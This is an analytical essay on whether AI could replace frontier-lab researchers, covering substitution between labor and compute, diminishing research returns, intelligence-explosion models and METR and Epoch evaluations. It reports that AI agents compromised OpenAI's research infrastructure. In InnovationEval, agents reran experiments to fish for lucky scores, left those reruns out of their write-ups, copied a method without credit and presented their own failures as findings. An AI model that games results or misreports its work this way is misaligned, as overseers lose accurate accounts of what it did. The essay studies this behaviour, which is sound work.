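A lab could therefore replace all its researchers with AI and hardly speed up. Suppose σ is 0.5, the weights are equal, and AI supplies as much research labor as the staff. Doubling the labor raises the lab's pace from 1 to 1.33. If the staff then leave, the pace returns to 1, a loss of 25%. With slightly more AI labor, the lab would pass the removal test, even though AI had made it only about a third faster with the staff still there.

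If labor alone set the pace, AI would have to supply three times as much labor as the staff to pass the test. A shortage of chips makes the test easier to pass because losing the staff slows the lab less. In that case, with ten times as much AI labor as human labor, removing the staff would slow the lab by less than 1%, but its pace would still fall short of Anthropic's threshold, which is a doubled pace.

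If a lab's research doesn't speed up, that therefore doesn't prove the lab still needs its researchers. AI may already be able to replace them, while the supply of chips limits how fast research can go.

### Whitfill and Wu's opposite estimates

The value of σ inside frontier labs is very uncertain. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the first attempt to estimate it from the labs' own choices. It uses data on OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024, and DeepSeek from 2023 to 2024.

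The method estimates σ from how labs respond to changes in relative prices. When compute becomes cheaper relative to researchers, a lab that minimizes its costs will buy more compute per employee. If wages double relative to the price of compute, compute per employee should rise by a factor of 2^σ, so at σ = 0 it wouldn't change.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ with two models:

| | Compute model | Frontier-experiments model |
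|---|---|---|
| Input combined with labor | Total research compute | Number of experiments near the size of the largest models |
| Estimated σ | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Meaning | Labor replaces compute easily | Labor can't replace experiments |

A negative σ is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The results differ because compute became cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. Labs spent a growing share of their money on compute as its price fell, as one would expect if compute could replace labor. But the largest training runs grew faster than prices fell. If the price of compute halves while the largest run becomes ten times as big, an experiment at 1% of that run's size costs five times as much. If a lab spends a growing share of its budget on experiments even as each one gets more expensive, it probably can't replace them with labor.

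One reason to prefer the frontier-experiments model is that taking account of the size of training runs changed the estimate more than it should have if total research compute were the right input. But this model relies more heavily on the weakest data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of frontier experiments, one of the model's two inputs, is the same for every company and year. The model explains 98% of the variation in the data, but part of that fit is automatic because training compute appears on both sides of the equation.

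The ratio of one-third is doubtful, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute that year. The two estimates depend on changes over time, so an incorrect ratio would not affect them if the true ratio stayed constant. If the true ratio changed a lot, both estimates could be wrong.

The other data also required guesswork. Headcounts included product and operations staff, and many wages came from job postings and salary websites. There were only 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge these problems and add that prices and hiring may influence each other, that σ may not be constant, and that their models treat all workers as equally good.

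Whitfill and Wu report that other versions of the analysis gave qualitatively similar results. Using only DeepMind's data, for example, gave estimates of 2.30 and −0.01. But when they calculated compute prices differently, the compute model's estimate fell to 0.89, which technically makes labor and compute complements. This would matter little in practice, since the equal-weights ceiling at that value is roughly 300-fold. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive.

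### The argument from other industries

Epoch AI had no reliable estimate of the elasticity of substitution (σ) for AI research, so it used a manufacturing study's estimate of 0.7 between labor and capital. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes Epoch AI's argument that this value is low enough to stop a software-driven acceleration before efficiency has improved tenfold. Forethought calculates that, with σ at 0.7 and equal weights on labor and compute, research could go at most about six times as fast as today. Across the range of σ that economists have estimated for other industries, that maximum varies from about 2 to 100 times today's speed.

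Forethought expects compute to be less of a constraint in AI research. A lab can often learn about a large model by experimenting on a small one, whereas a washing-machine factory can't learn much from building tiny washing machines. Abundant labor could also help a lab choose more informative experiments, stop failing ones early and fix bugs before they waste chip time. The lab could also put more effort into improvements that need few experiments, such as better software for running existing models.

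A lab could also change how it does research. Estimates of σ tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because companies reorganize production to use whatever input has become plentiful. Factories may take years to reorganize, but Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers could do it in days or weeks, in which case σ might soon approach 1. However, the lab would still need to test new research methods, and AI can't finish a month-long training run in a day by thinking faster.

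Another objection is that the economic estimates measure the effect of more workers, not better ones. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a lab were as good as its best. At σ = 0.5 with equal weights, no increase in the number of workers could make progress six times as fast. The estimates also come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varies by a factor of about two, so they are a poor guide to what happens when labor grows a thousandfold.

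These are good reasons to distrust 0.7 as an estimate for AI labs, but they don't establish a higher one. Forethought's preferred range, about 0.83 to 1, rests largely on the judgement that a maximum speed below 10 times today's is implausible. This assumes an answer to the question in dispute, since someone who expects a low ceiling could infer a low σ by the same reasoning. Forethought acknowledges that a skeptic could argue this, and puts the chance that software alone could raise effective compute 100,000-fold within a year at only 10–40%.

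### What researchers expect

People who run these experiments also disagree. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. They imagined AI copies of every employee providing 900 times as much labor, as in Davidson and Houlden's definition of ASARA. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its usual rate, and the company would have extra compute to run the copies.

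Most of the five said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run, and one said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute. They thought overall progress might be 2 to 20 times as fast. In the equal-weights formula, these speeds correspond to σ between about 0.5 and 0.93, most of the range in dispute.

The researchers disagreed most about how much labs could gain from smaller experiments. One expected that running experiments at smaller scales wherever possible would speed up the experimental part of a project by 5%, while another expected a tenfold speedup. Writing the code already tends to hold up small experiments, so faster coding would allow many more of them. But some methods work only in large models. One researcher suggested that training on human feedback might not have improved GPT-2, although it worked well on its larger successors.

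The interviewees also disagreed about whether the speedup would last. One expected three years of progress in under four months but thought ten years of progress would still take three or four years. Another expected a threefold speedup over the first three years' worth of progress and a five- to tenfold speedup over ten years' worth. The interviews included only five people, all found through the interviewers' professional networks, so they are better evidence of disagreement than of a likely speedup.

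*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gives more direct evidence, though only at small scale. AI models designed experiments that a separate coding agent ran on a single chip, with a limit of 40 hours of chip time. Anthropic's Opus 5.0 needed less chip time to reach a given score when it spent more effort on reasoning. In one version, the model had to keep thinking between experiments until it had produced at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It often predicted results and listed conditions for stopping an experiment early.

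This version was 1.38 times as efficient with compute as the same model at its highest ordinary setting. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped. Even from a clear gain, we couldn't infer the value of σ, because more labor helps somewhat whenever σ is above zero. The tasks were also easy to check and needed little compute, and the interviewed researchers expected labor to help most on such tasks.

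### When better software stretches the compute

The CES formula describes how inputs combine at a single moment, so by itself it can't show how a feedback loop develops. Whitfill and Wu use it in a model where better software lets a lab run more AI researchers on the same chips. In that model, progress can't run away if labor and experiment compute are complements, unless improvements get easier to find as they accumulate.

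One proposal replaces the static formula with a dynamic model in which better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If a lab's methods become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Research effort then doubles whatever the value of σ, because both inputs have doubled.

This works only if the lab can keep learning from experiments at that level of capability. Once its methods are twice as efficient, its largest training run also produces a more capable model. If the models used in experiments have to improve along with it, each experiment takes as much compute as before, and the lab can't run any more of them.

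Forethought replies that progress in algorithms has not slowed over the past decade, even though training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, which has sharply reduced the number of possible near-frontier experiments. This is a strong argument against the claim that progress requires a fixed number of such experiments. It is weaker evidence about the future, because labs may have coped by learning to extrapolate from smaller runs, and that skill may have limits. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage was far larger on a harder target than on an easy one, so a lab that relied on small tests could underestimate its most important ideas.

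### OpenAI's restrictions in summer 2026

A sudden cut in a lab's compute could provide evidence about σ, and OpenAI's safety restrictions last summer looked like such a cut. On July 20, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release stopped for two weeks. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on Astra to more secure systems because of early evidence that the model had dangerous cyber capabilities.

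In the week after the August restrictions, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decrease. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analyzed, and that the total for that work fell by only about 2%.

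The August restrictions therefore show that compute can move easily from one model to another, but not whether labor can replace compute, because total compute hardly changed. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* suggests that restricting one model may redirect compute without slowing overall progress. That is possible, but OpenAI reported only where the chips went and not how much researchers learned from using them, so the other projects could have been nearly as valuable as the Astra work or much less valuable.

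The July shutdown came closer to a test, because training compute fell sharply while the staff stayed. But many employees were busy adapting their work to the new security rules, and OpenAI published no measure of research progress for those weeks. Its record number of experiments per researcher in August isn't conclusive either, because the company's compute had also grown significantly since 2025.

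### Experiments that could measure σ

A lab could get better evidence by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest, although they note that this would be expensive. The lab could then compare the teams' progress, for example by measuring the compute multipliers of the improvements they find at a larger scale than the teams used.

The differences in labor would have to be large. With equal weights and fixed compute, the formula predicts these speedups:

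| σ | Twice the labor | 100 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 10 |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 35 |

Doubling a team's labor could show whether σ is close to zero, as in Whitfill and Wu's frontier-experiments model. It could hardly distinguish 0.5 from 1, because noise in research progress would hide a 6% difference. A hundredfold increase would easily distinguish them. A lab couldn't hire that many people for a trial, but it could run that many AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues propose AI labor as a cheaper alternative to human labor.

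If the extra labor comes from AI agents, the result again depends on the elasticity of substitution between human and AI workers. If a hundred times as many agents barely speed up a team, the cause could be a shortage of compute or the agents' poor judgement. Giving some teams more compute as well would help distinguish these causes. If extra agents help much more when a team also has extra compute, compute was probably the constraint.

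The trial would also have to last long enough for teams to change their methods. A two-week trial might produce a low estimate of σ because teams were still working the old way, and Forethought's argument depends on what happens after labs reorganize.

A survey would be much cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers could reveal a severe bottleneck, but managers have no experience working with a hundred times as much labor.

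A lab could also test how well small experiments predict large ones. It could rank a random sample of ideas using small training runs, then test all of them at a much larger scale, including those that did badly in the small runs. If the rankings mostly agreed, many AI researchers could make progress by running many small experiments. If the best ideas at large scale often looked useless in small runs, the lab would still need large experiments, however many AI researchers it had.

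## Why the threshold moves as ideas get harder to find

Even with plenty of experiment compute, a lab may need more research each year to keep improving at the same rate, because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. AI that could do all of this year's research might then sustain only half of this year's pace next year. Economists have measured how quickly improvements get harder to find in many other fields.

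### Research productivity outside AI

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, studied Moore's law, the pattern in which the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Keeping this up takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Charles Jones, who made the weak-link argument about automation, is one of the four economists behind the paper. They split growth into two factors:

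growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Many economic models assume that research productivity is constant, so a fixed number of researchers can produce the same percentage growth every year. To test this, the economists divided R&D spending by the average earnings of college-educated men, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. This measure includes spending on equipment and gives less weight to lower-paid, presumably less talented, researchers.

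In their 2017 working paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculate that research effort on chips rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while chip density kept growing at about 35% a year. Research productivity therefore fell 18-fold. A machine that did as much research as the whole chip industry did in 1971 would increase the density of 2014 chips by about 2% a year instead of 35%.

Other fields show a similar pattern:

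| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 5-fold | 12-fold |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold |
| Heart disease (clinical trials) | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold |
| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |

How far research productivity fell depends on what counts as relevant research. For chips, the fall ranges from 8-fold under a narrow definition to 26-fold under a broad one. For corn, it is 52-fold if research on pests and weeds is excluded. But cotton's research productivity rose slightly when that research was included.

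Research productivity doesn't always decline steadily. Bloom and colleagues measured it for cancer by comparing the years of life saved with the number of published clinical trials. It rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then fell from more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people for each trial in 1985 to just over one in 2006. Ideas in a young field may get easier to find before they get harder.

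### Disputes over the yardstick

Much of the criticism is about measuring progress in percentages. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short note on the working paper, asks why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues partly agree, writing that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper.

Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argues that total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the amounts of labor and capital don't explain, grows linearly rather than exponentially. On a scale where US productivity in 1947 equals 1, it has risen by about 0.0245 every year since. That was growth of 2.45% at first, but only about 1.2% once the level had doubled. Philippon fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to the data up to 1983 and used both to predict the years to 2019. Both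 fitted the early data equally well, but the straight line predicted the later years much better. Across 23 countries, the exponential model's ten-year forecast errors were 30–60% larger than the linear model's.

Later work supports Philippon. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Callum Jones (not Charles Jones), Lopez-Salido and Philippon found that US data favored additive growth even when they started with a low prior probability for it. But a comment in *Discussion on Thomas Philippon’s paper on TFP growth being linear* cites a critique which concluded that exponential curves fit better over longer periods. According to that critique, the straight line's recent advantage comes from how the models treat random errors. Philippon also finds that the size of the yearly increase has changed a few times, including around 1930 in the US, so growth in his model is linear only between those changes.

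Additive growth would make the decline smaller, but it would still be large. If the yearly steps have stayed the same size since the 1930s while research effort rose 23-fold, each researcher now contributes about a 23rd as much to each step, a fall of about 23-fold instead of 41-fold.

*Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?* (Alston and Pardey, 2022) objects that Bloom and colleagues compare each year's growth with the same year's researchers. Research may take years to raise growth, and old knowledge loses value. With a long delay, today's growth comes from a smaller past workforce, so dividing that growth by today's workforce makes researchers look less productive than they were. But if effort grows steadily and the delay stays constant, this error is the same size every year and can't create a downward trend. Delays are probably also much shorter at a frontier lab, which can use an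 improvement in its next model.

Ideas may not be getting scarcer. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) found that US firms' patents per unit of R&D have increased. Firms that patent more still tend to become more productive, but after accounting for patents, average growth has declined. For the removal test, it makes no difference whether a lab finds fewer ideas or gets less progress from each one. It does matter for measurement, because a lab could report more experiments and more new methods per researcher every year while its models improved no faster.

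### The law of motion

Economists describe this process with a formula called a law of motion:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, which for a lab's software could be the product of all its compute multipliers so far. R is research effort, combining research labor and experiment compute, and c is a constant.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort speeds up progress at a given moment. At λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace. λ is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. Davidson and Houlden use 0.6 in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which means that doubling the effort makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

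The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as technology advances. At β = 0 they don't get harder, and at β = 1 each doubling of the technology level A halves the growth that a given effort produces.

The ratio r = λ/β is the returns to research, the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If both grow at steady rates, technology grows r times as fast as research effort. The 2017 working paper's estimates of β, which assume λ = 1, imply very different values of r:

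| Field | β | r | Effort needed for the same growth rate after technology doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 5 | 1.15 times |
| Individual firms (sales) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.1 times |
| Whole US economy | 3.4 | 0.3 | 11 times |
| Corn yields | 4.5 | 0.2 | 23 times |

Chips have by far the best returns, even though their research productivity fell quickly. Bloom and colleagues explain that it fell because the industry expanded its research so fast and used up the easier improvements sooner. A rapid fall in research productivity is therefore not a sign that a field is nearly exhausted.

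### What happens when research effort stays constant

If effort stays constant, A^β rises by the same amount each year, and growth slows in proportion. Starting from a growth rate of g₀, the rate after t years is:

g₀ / (1 + β × g₀ × t)

With β = 1 and an initial growth rate of 100% a year, the rate halves after one year and falls to a quarter of its initial value after three. The 100% is a continuously compounding rate, so a lab that sustained it for a year would improve its technology 2.7-fold.

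| Years | Growth rate at constant effort | Technology at constant effort | Technology if growth stays at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 50% | 2 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 25% | 4 | 20 |
| 7 | 12.5% | 8 | 1,097 |

At constant effort, technology still improves by the same amount every year, which is the kind of additive growth Philippon describes. The growth rate falls much more slowly when β is small. With the values for chips, it would fall only from 35% to about 9% after 43 years of constant effort.

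### Which team AI has to match

AI that exactly matched a lab's staff and never improved would supply constant research labor. If the lab's experiment compute also stayed constant, and its technology behaved as in the table above, the AI-run lab would make as much progress as a lab that kept the same staff and chips. But it would make 31% less progress over the first year, and 54% less over three years, than a lab that expanded fast enough to maintain 100% growth, measured on a logarithmic scale. Since the removal test allows a loss of up to 25%, the same AI would pass when compared with the constant lab and fail when compared with the expanding one.

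These numbers are close to real ones. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on compute grew roughly 3.7-fold a year and its staff roughly 2.3-fold. The efficiency of training language models grew about threefold a year. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort, total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, which gives an r of about 0.96. Research productivity would have fallen 18-fold in two and a half years, while the same fall in chip research took more than four decades.

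Holding effort constant would slow such a lab by an amount that depends on both λ and r, and λ can't be inferred from long-run growth rates. With r at 0.96, growth would fall by 53% in the first year if λ is 1, but by 41% if λ is 0.6.

In practice, a lab that replaced its researchers would probably go on buying chips. On the OpenAI figures, if compute kept growing at its usual rate while research labor stayed constant, the growth rate would eventually settle about 25% below its earlier level. That is right at the limit for full substitution. (This assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labor and compute. If it is lower, the constant supply of labor would hold the lab back more.)

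A removal test should therefore state which year's team AI has to match, and how fast that team's labor and compute would otherwise have grown. Matching an old team is much easier, because labs grow quickly. After three years of growth at OpenAI's rate, a lab would have about 12 times as many staff, so AI equal to the original team would supply only a twelfth of the labor the lab needed. The most informative comparison is with the staff and chips the lab would have had during the test, since the practical question is whether the lab could do without them.

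### When AI improves its own research labor

An AI workforce probably wouldn't stay at a constant level, because it would be improving itself. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, illustrates the possible outcomes with a simple model in which one AI system writes one research paper a month. After two papers, it has doubled its efficiency, so the same chips can run two copies.

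Suppose the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18. The workforce grows too slowly to keep up, so successive doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If those two doublings take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the times are 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If that pattern continued indefinitely, progress would become infinite within eight months, so some physical limit would have to stop it.

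In the law of motion, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1, as long as research effort grows in proportion to software. At r = 1, each doubling of software takes twice as much work as the last, but twice as much labor is available to do it, so every doubling takes the same time. Progress that is slowing down may still be fast for a while. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. If r is 3 instead, the second doubling takes 19 days and the fifth takes less than 5.

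A lab with r below 1 could therefore still pass a one-year removal test if its AI labor started well above the level of its staff. If the AI only just matched the staff, the lab's ability to keep up its pace would depend heavily on r.

### Estimates for AI software

The best data available to Eth and Davidson came from Epoch AI's study of image-recognition software between 2012 and 2022, which measured research effort by the number of researchers in the field. Its median estimate of r was 1.4, and the range was 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates in related fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how efficiently reinforcement learning uses data, and 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic problem.

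These studies measured efficiency, which leaves out some ways that AI software improves. Eth and Davidson allowed for this by raising their best guess to between 1 and 4, then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 for a lab whose hardware stays fixed. They concluded that feedback could plausibly outrun diminishing returns, though they weren't confident that it would.

Davidson and Houlden later made the adjustments one at a time:

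| Step | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Start with image recognition | 1.4 |
| Count the greater capability that efficient training makes possible | 2.8 |
| Count improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
| Allow for experiment compute that stops growing | 3 |
| Allow for hardware that stays at the same scale | 1.7 |
| Allow for returns getting worse by 2030 | 1.2 |

Only the starting point is a direct estimate of r. The later steps combine some evidence with a lot of judgement, and Davidson and Houlden's final range is 0.4 to 3.6. The median is above 1, but the range extends far enough on both sides of 1 that we can't tell from it whether progress would accelerate.

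A later critique makes a much larger deduction for compute. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort and stops growing, AI can increase only the remaining third. With an elasticity of 1 between labor and compute, that cuts effective returns to a third of r. The estimate of 0.96 from OpenAI's figures falls to 0.32. The critique's other estimates, which measure research effort by the number of published papers, have central values that fall from above 1 to below 1.

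The size of this deduction accounts for much of the disagreement. Davidson and Houlden cut their estimate by only a quarter for the case where compute stops growing, because they think the number of experiments near the size of the largest models wasn't rising anyway. If so, the historical data already reflect a shortage of the most important experiments. But if smaller experiments matter more, growing compute probably drove more of the past progress, and the critique's larger deduction is more appropriate. Replacing the one-quarter cut with a two-thirds cut would lower their final estimate from 1.2 to about 0.5.

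The other big difference is whether efficiency accounts for most of the improvement in AI software. The critique's 0.32 includes neither of Davidson and Houlden's upward adjustments for capability and later training. Applying both would raise it to 0.93, almost back to the dividing line. There is a good case for some upward adjustment, because a more capable AI researcher may be worth more than several extra copies of a weaker one. But nobody has measured well how many extra copies a given gain in capability is worth. Davidson and Houlden base their doubling for capability on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity.

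The data on research effort are weak too. Counting papers on language processing misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections that language models adopted from image recognition. Counting only OpenAI's staff and chips leaves out academic research. If academic research grew more slowly than OpenAI did, including it would lower the measured growth of total effort and raise the estimate of r. The measures of progress are also crude, since they average over several years and could miss a recent acceleration.

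### Whether AI research resembles older fields

The data on chips and crops cover about four decades, but those on image recognition cover one and those on OpenAI only three years. Anyone who looked only at cancer research from 1975 to 1985 would have concluded that ideas were getting easier to find, just before the trend reversed. A few good years at AI labs could be equally misleading. AI progress is easier to measure in one respect, because the technology changes so quickly that a decade of data includes far more doublings than a decade of crop yields.

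A more serious difference is that the value of a new AI method can depend on how much compute a lab uses, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer. A lab that bought more chips could therefore see its measured efficiency rise without finding any new ideas, and crediting its researchers with the whole gain would make the estimate of r too high. Eth and Davidson also raise the possibility that each increase in computing power gave researchers easy improvements that nobody had been able to try before. If so, a lab with fixed hardware would stop getting them.

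Image recognition shows how much scale could matter. Epoch AI estimated that training efficiency doubled every 9 months, but OpenAI, which measured progress toward a fixed level of performance, found that it doubled every 16 months. Davidson and Houlden use this difference to lower their estimate of r from 3 to 1.7. The two studies also differ in other ways, so scale may not explain the whole gap. A lab could check the effect of scale by repeatedly testing its old and new methods at the same few model sizes, including large ones.

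The law of motion may also fail when research effort grows very quickly. Economists developed it for economies in which research effort and productivity grow by a few percent a year, while full automation could multiply a lab's research labor hundreds of times within months. The law doesn't limit how much research can happen in parallel, so with enough researchers it allows almost any amount of progress in a day. But experiments take time, and some depend on the results of earlier ones.

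The value of r also cannot stay constant forever, because research cannot improve software beyond its physical limits. Davidson and Houlden guess that when AI can first automate the research, software will still have room to become a million to ten quadrillion times more efficient. Because that range is so wide, even a precise estimate of r today would be little help in predicting how long an AI-run lab could keep up its pace.

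## Tests of AI on research tasks and research judgement

An AI-run lab could keep up its pace only if AI did research well. Outside evaluators and the labs test directly whether it does. Some tests give AI a goal and a fixed way of scoring the result, so it only has to find a method. Others require research judgement, the skill of choosing problems, designing informative experiments and deciding which results to pursue. AI now outperforms skilled people on many tests with a fixed goal, but it still does badly on most tests of judgement.

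### How METR estimates time horizons

The best-known measure of how well AI carries out specified work is METR's time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length means how long skilled people take. METR times people on a large set of software tasks, has AI agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the agents' success to the human times. In its simplest form, the curve is:

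ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × log₂(h / t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the horizon, and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right side is zero and p is 50%. With b at 0.6, a value chosen for illustration, a model with a horizon of 40 hours would have these success rates:

| Time a person would need | Chance of success |
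|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% |
| 8 hours | 80% |
| 40 hours | 50% |
| 160 hours | 23% |

Such a model would complete a chain of ten one-hour tasks only about two times in three, if failures were independent and it never retried. A lab therefore can't assume that a model with a week-long horizon can work unsupervised for a week.

Horizons have grown quickly. Anthropic reports a horizon of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that.

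The trend is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. METR also averages only the times of people who succeeded, and accounting for those who failed raises the horizons by 28–47%. The trend could still be biased if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, because those tasks would look shorter than they are.

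Equal proportional increases in time horizon don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

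### METR's update of November 2026

On November 20, METR published new results for public models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of tasks that models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year.

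This is difficult partly because the tasks have to be so long. Earlier in 2026, METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, which was close to the limit of METR's existing tasks. The new set includes much longer tasks, but the times humans would need for them are estimates. Timing several experts on a month-long task would be expensive, and newer models might appear before the experts finished.

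A METR employee had predicted this problem in the post *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, doubting that colleagues could create similar software tasks hard enough to measure AI's true horizon through the end of the year. By the time of the post, agents had already managed, though not perfectly, some very well-specified projects that would take people weeks or months, such as writing a web browser or a C compiler. AI did better on such work than its measured horizon suggested.

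Research tasks are also hard to score, because judging a research plan takes an expert, whereas a computer can check whether code works. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, describes some tasks in METR's update that required expert judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

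### Experiments with a fixed goal

The 2024 benchmark RE-Bench was an early attempt to compare AI with experts on machine-learning research. According to Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, agents and human experts worked on seven open-ended problems with the same time limits. Budget size mattered a great deal in METR's testing. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that agents often solve simple, low-budget tasks faster than people but fall behind as budgets grow and tasks get harder.

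AI is now far ahead of skilled people on some tasks. In Anthropic's test of speeding up training code, Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speedup, while a skilled person achieves about a fourfold speedup in four to eight hours. Speedups multiply, so 52-fold equals just under three successive fourfold speedups. Anthropic notes that the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The human figure covers a day's work at most, so it doesn't show what a top engineer could achieve in a month. The rise in AI's results on the same test, from threefold to 52-fold in under a year, is more informative.

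Agents have also designed their own experiments when people supplied the score. In April 2026, Anthropic had a team of Claude agents work on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, scoring each method by the share of a performance gap it closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, but they used about $18,000 of compute and 800 hours of combined working time, roughly ten times the hours two people work in a week. The agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size production models, and a lab needs people, or better AI, to anticipate that kind of failure.

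### Finding a method as good as a published one

Epoch AI's InnovationEval gives agents less help. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a technique for post-training, the further training a model receives after its main run, that would beat a strong existing method. For comparison, they used a recent paper by human researchers on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen the paper and had no internet access. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 GPU-hours (hours on one AI chip).

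Neither Sol nor Fable 5 found anything comparable to SDPO. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gains on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after comparing scores at similar running times and leaving out gains that broke the spirit of the task. That improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

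Both agents nevertheless wrote as if they had succeeded. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by luck more likely. If a method does nothing and scores typically vary by one point from run to run, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points too high on average. The agents' reasoning showed that they knew this. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved version of the model), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol's write-up left them out. Someone had to check every result to find out what the agents had achieved.

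By the time Epoch AI finished its analysis, newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. None of the models matched the paper, even when they had memorized its contents or could read them, so their problem wasn't only a lack of ideas.

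InnovationEval is still a small test, with one paper and a few models. It also holds agents to a high standard, because published papers are mostly successes. A good researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours and no knowledge of SDPO might easily have failed too. The 15% figure shows that the agents fell well short of one good human result, but not how they compare with the typical researcher, who also fails often.

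AI also misinterprets results in less ambitious work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested AI on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly. The best models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, met 65% of the standards that staff have to meet. They were good at generating promising research directions but struggled to turn them into usable experiments. In one pilot study, Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

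### Choosing the next step

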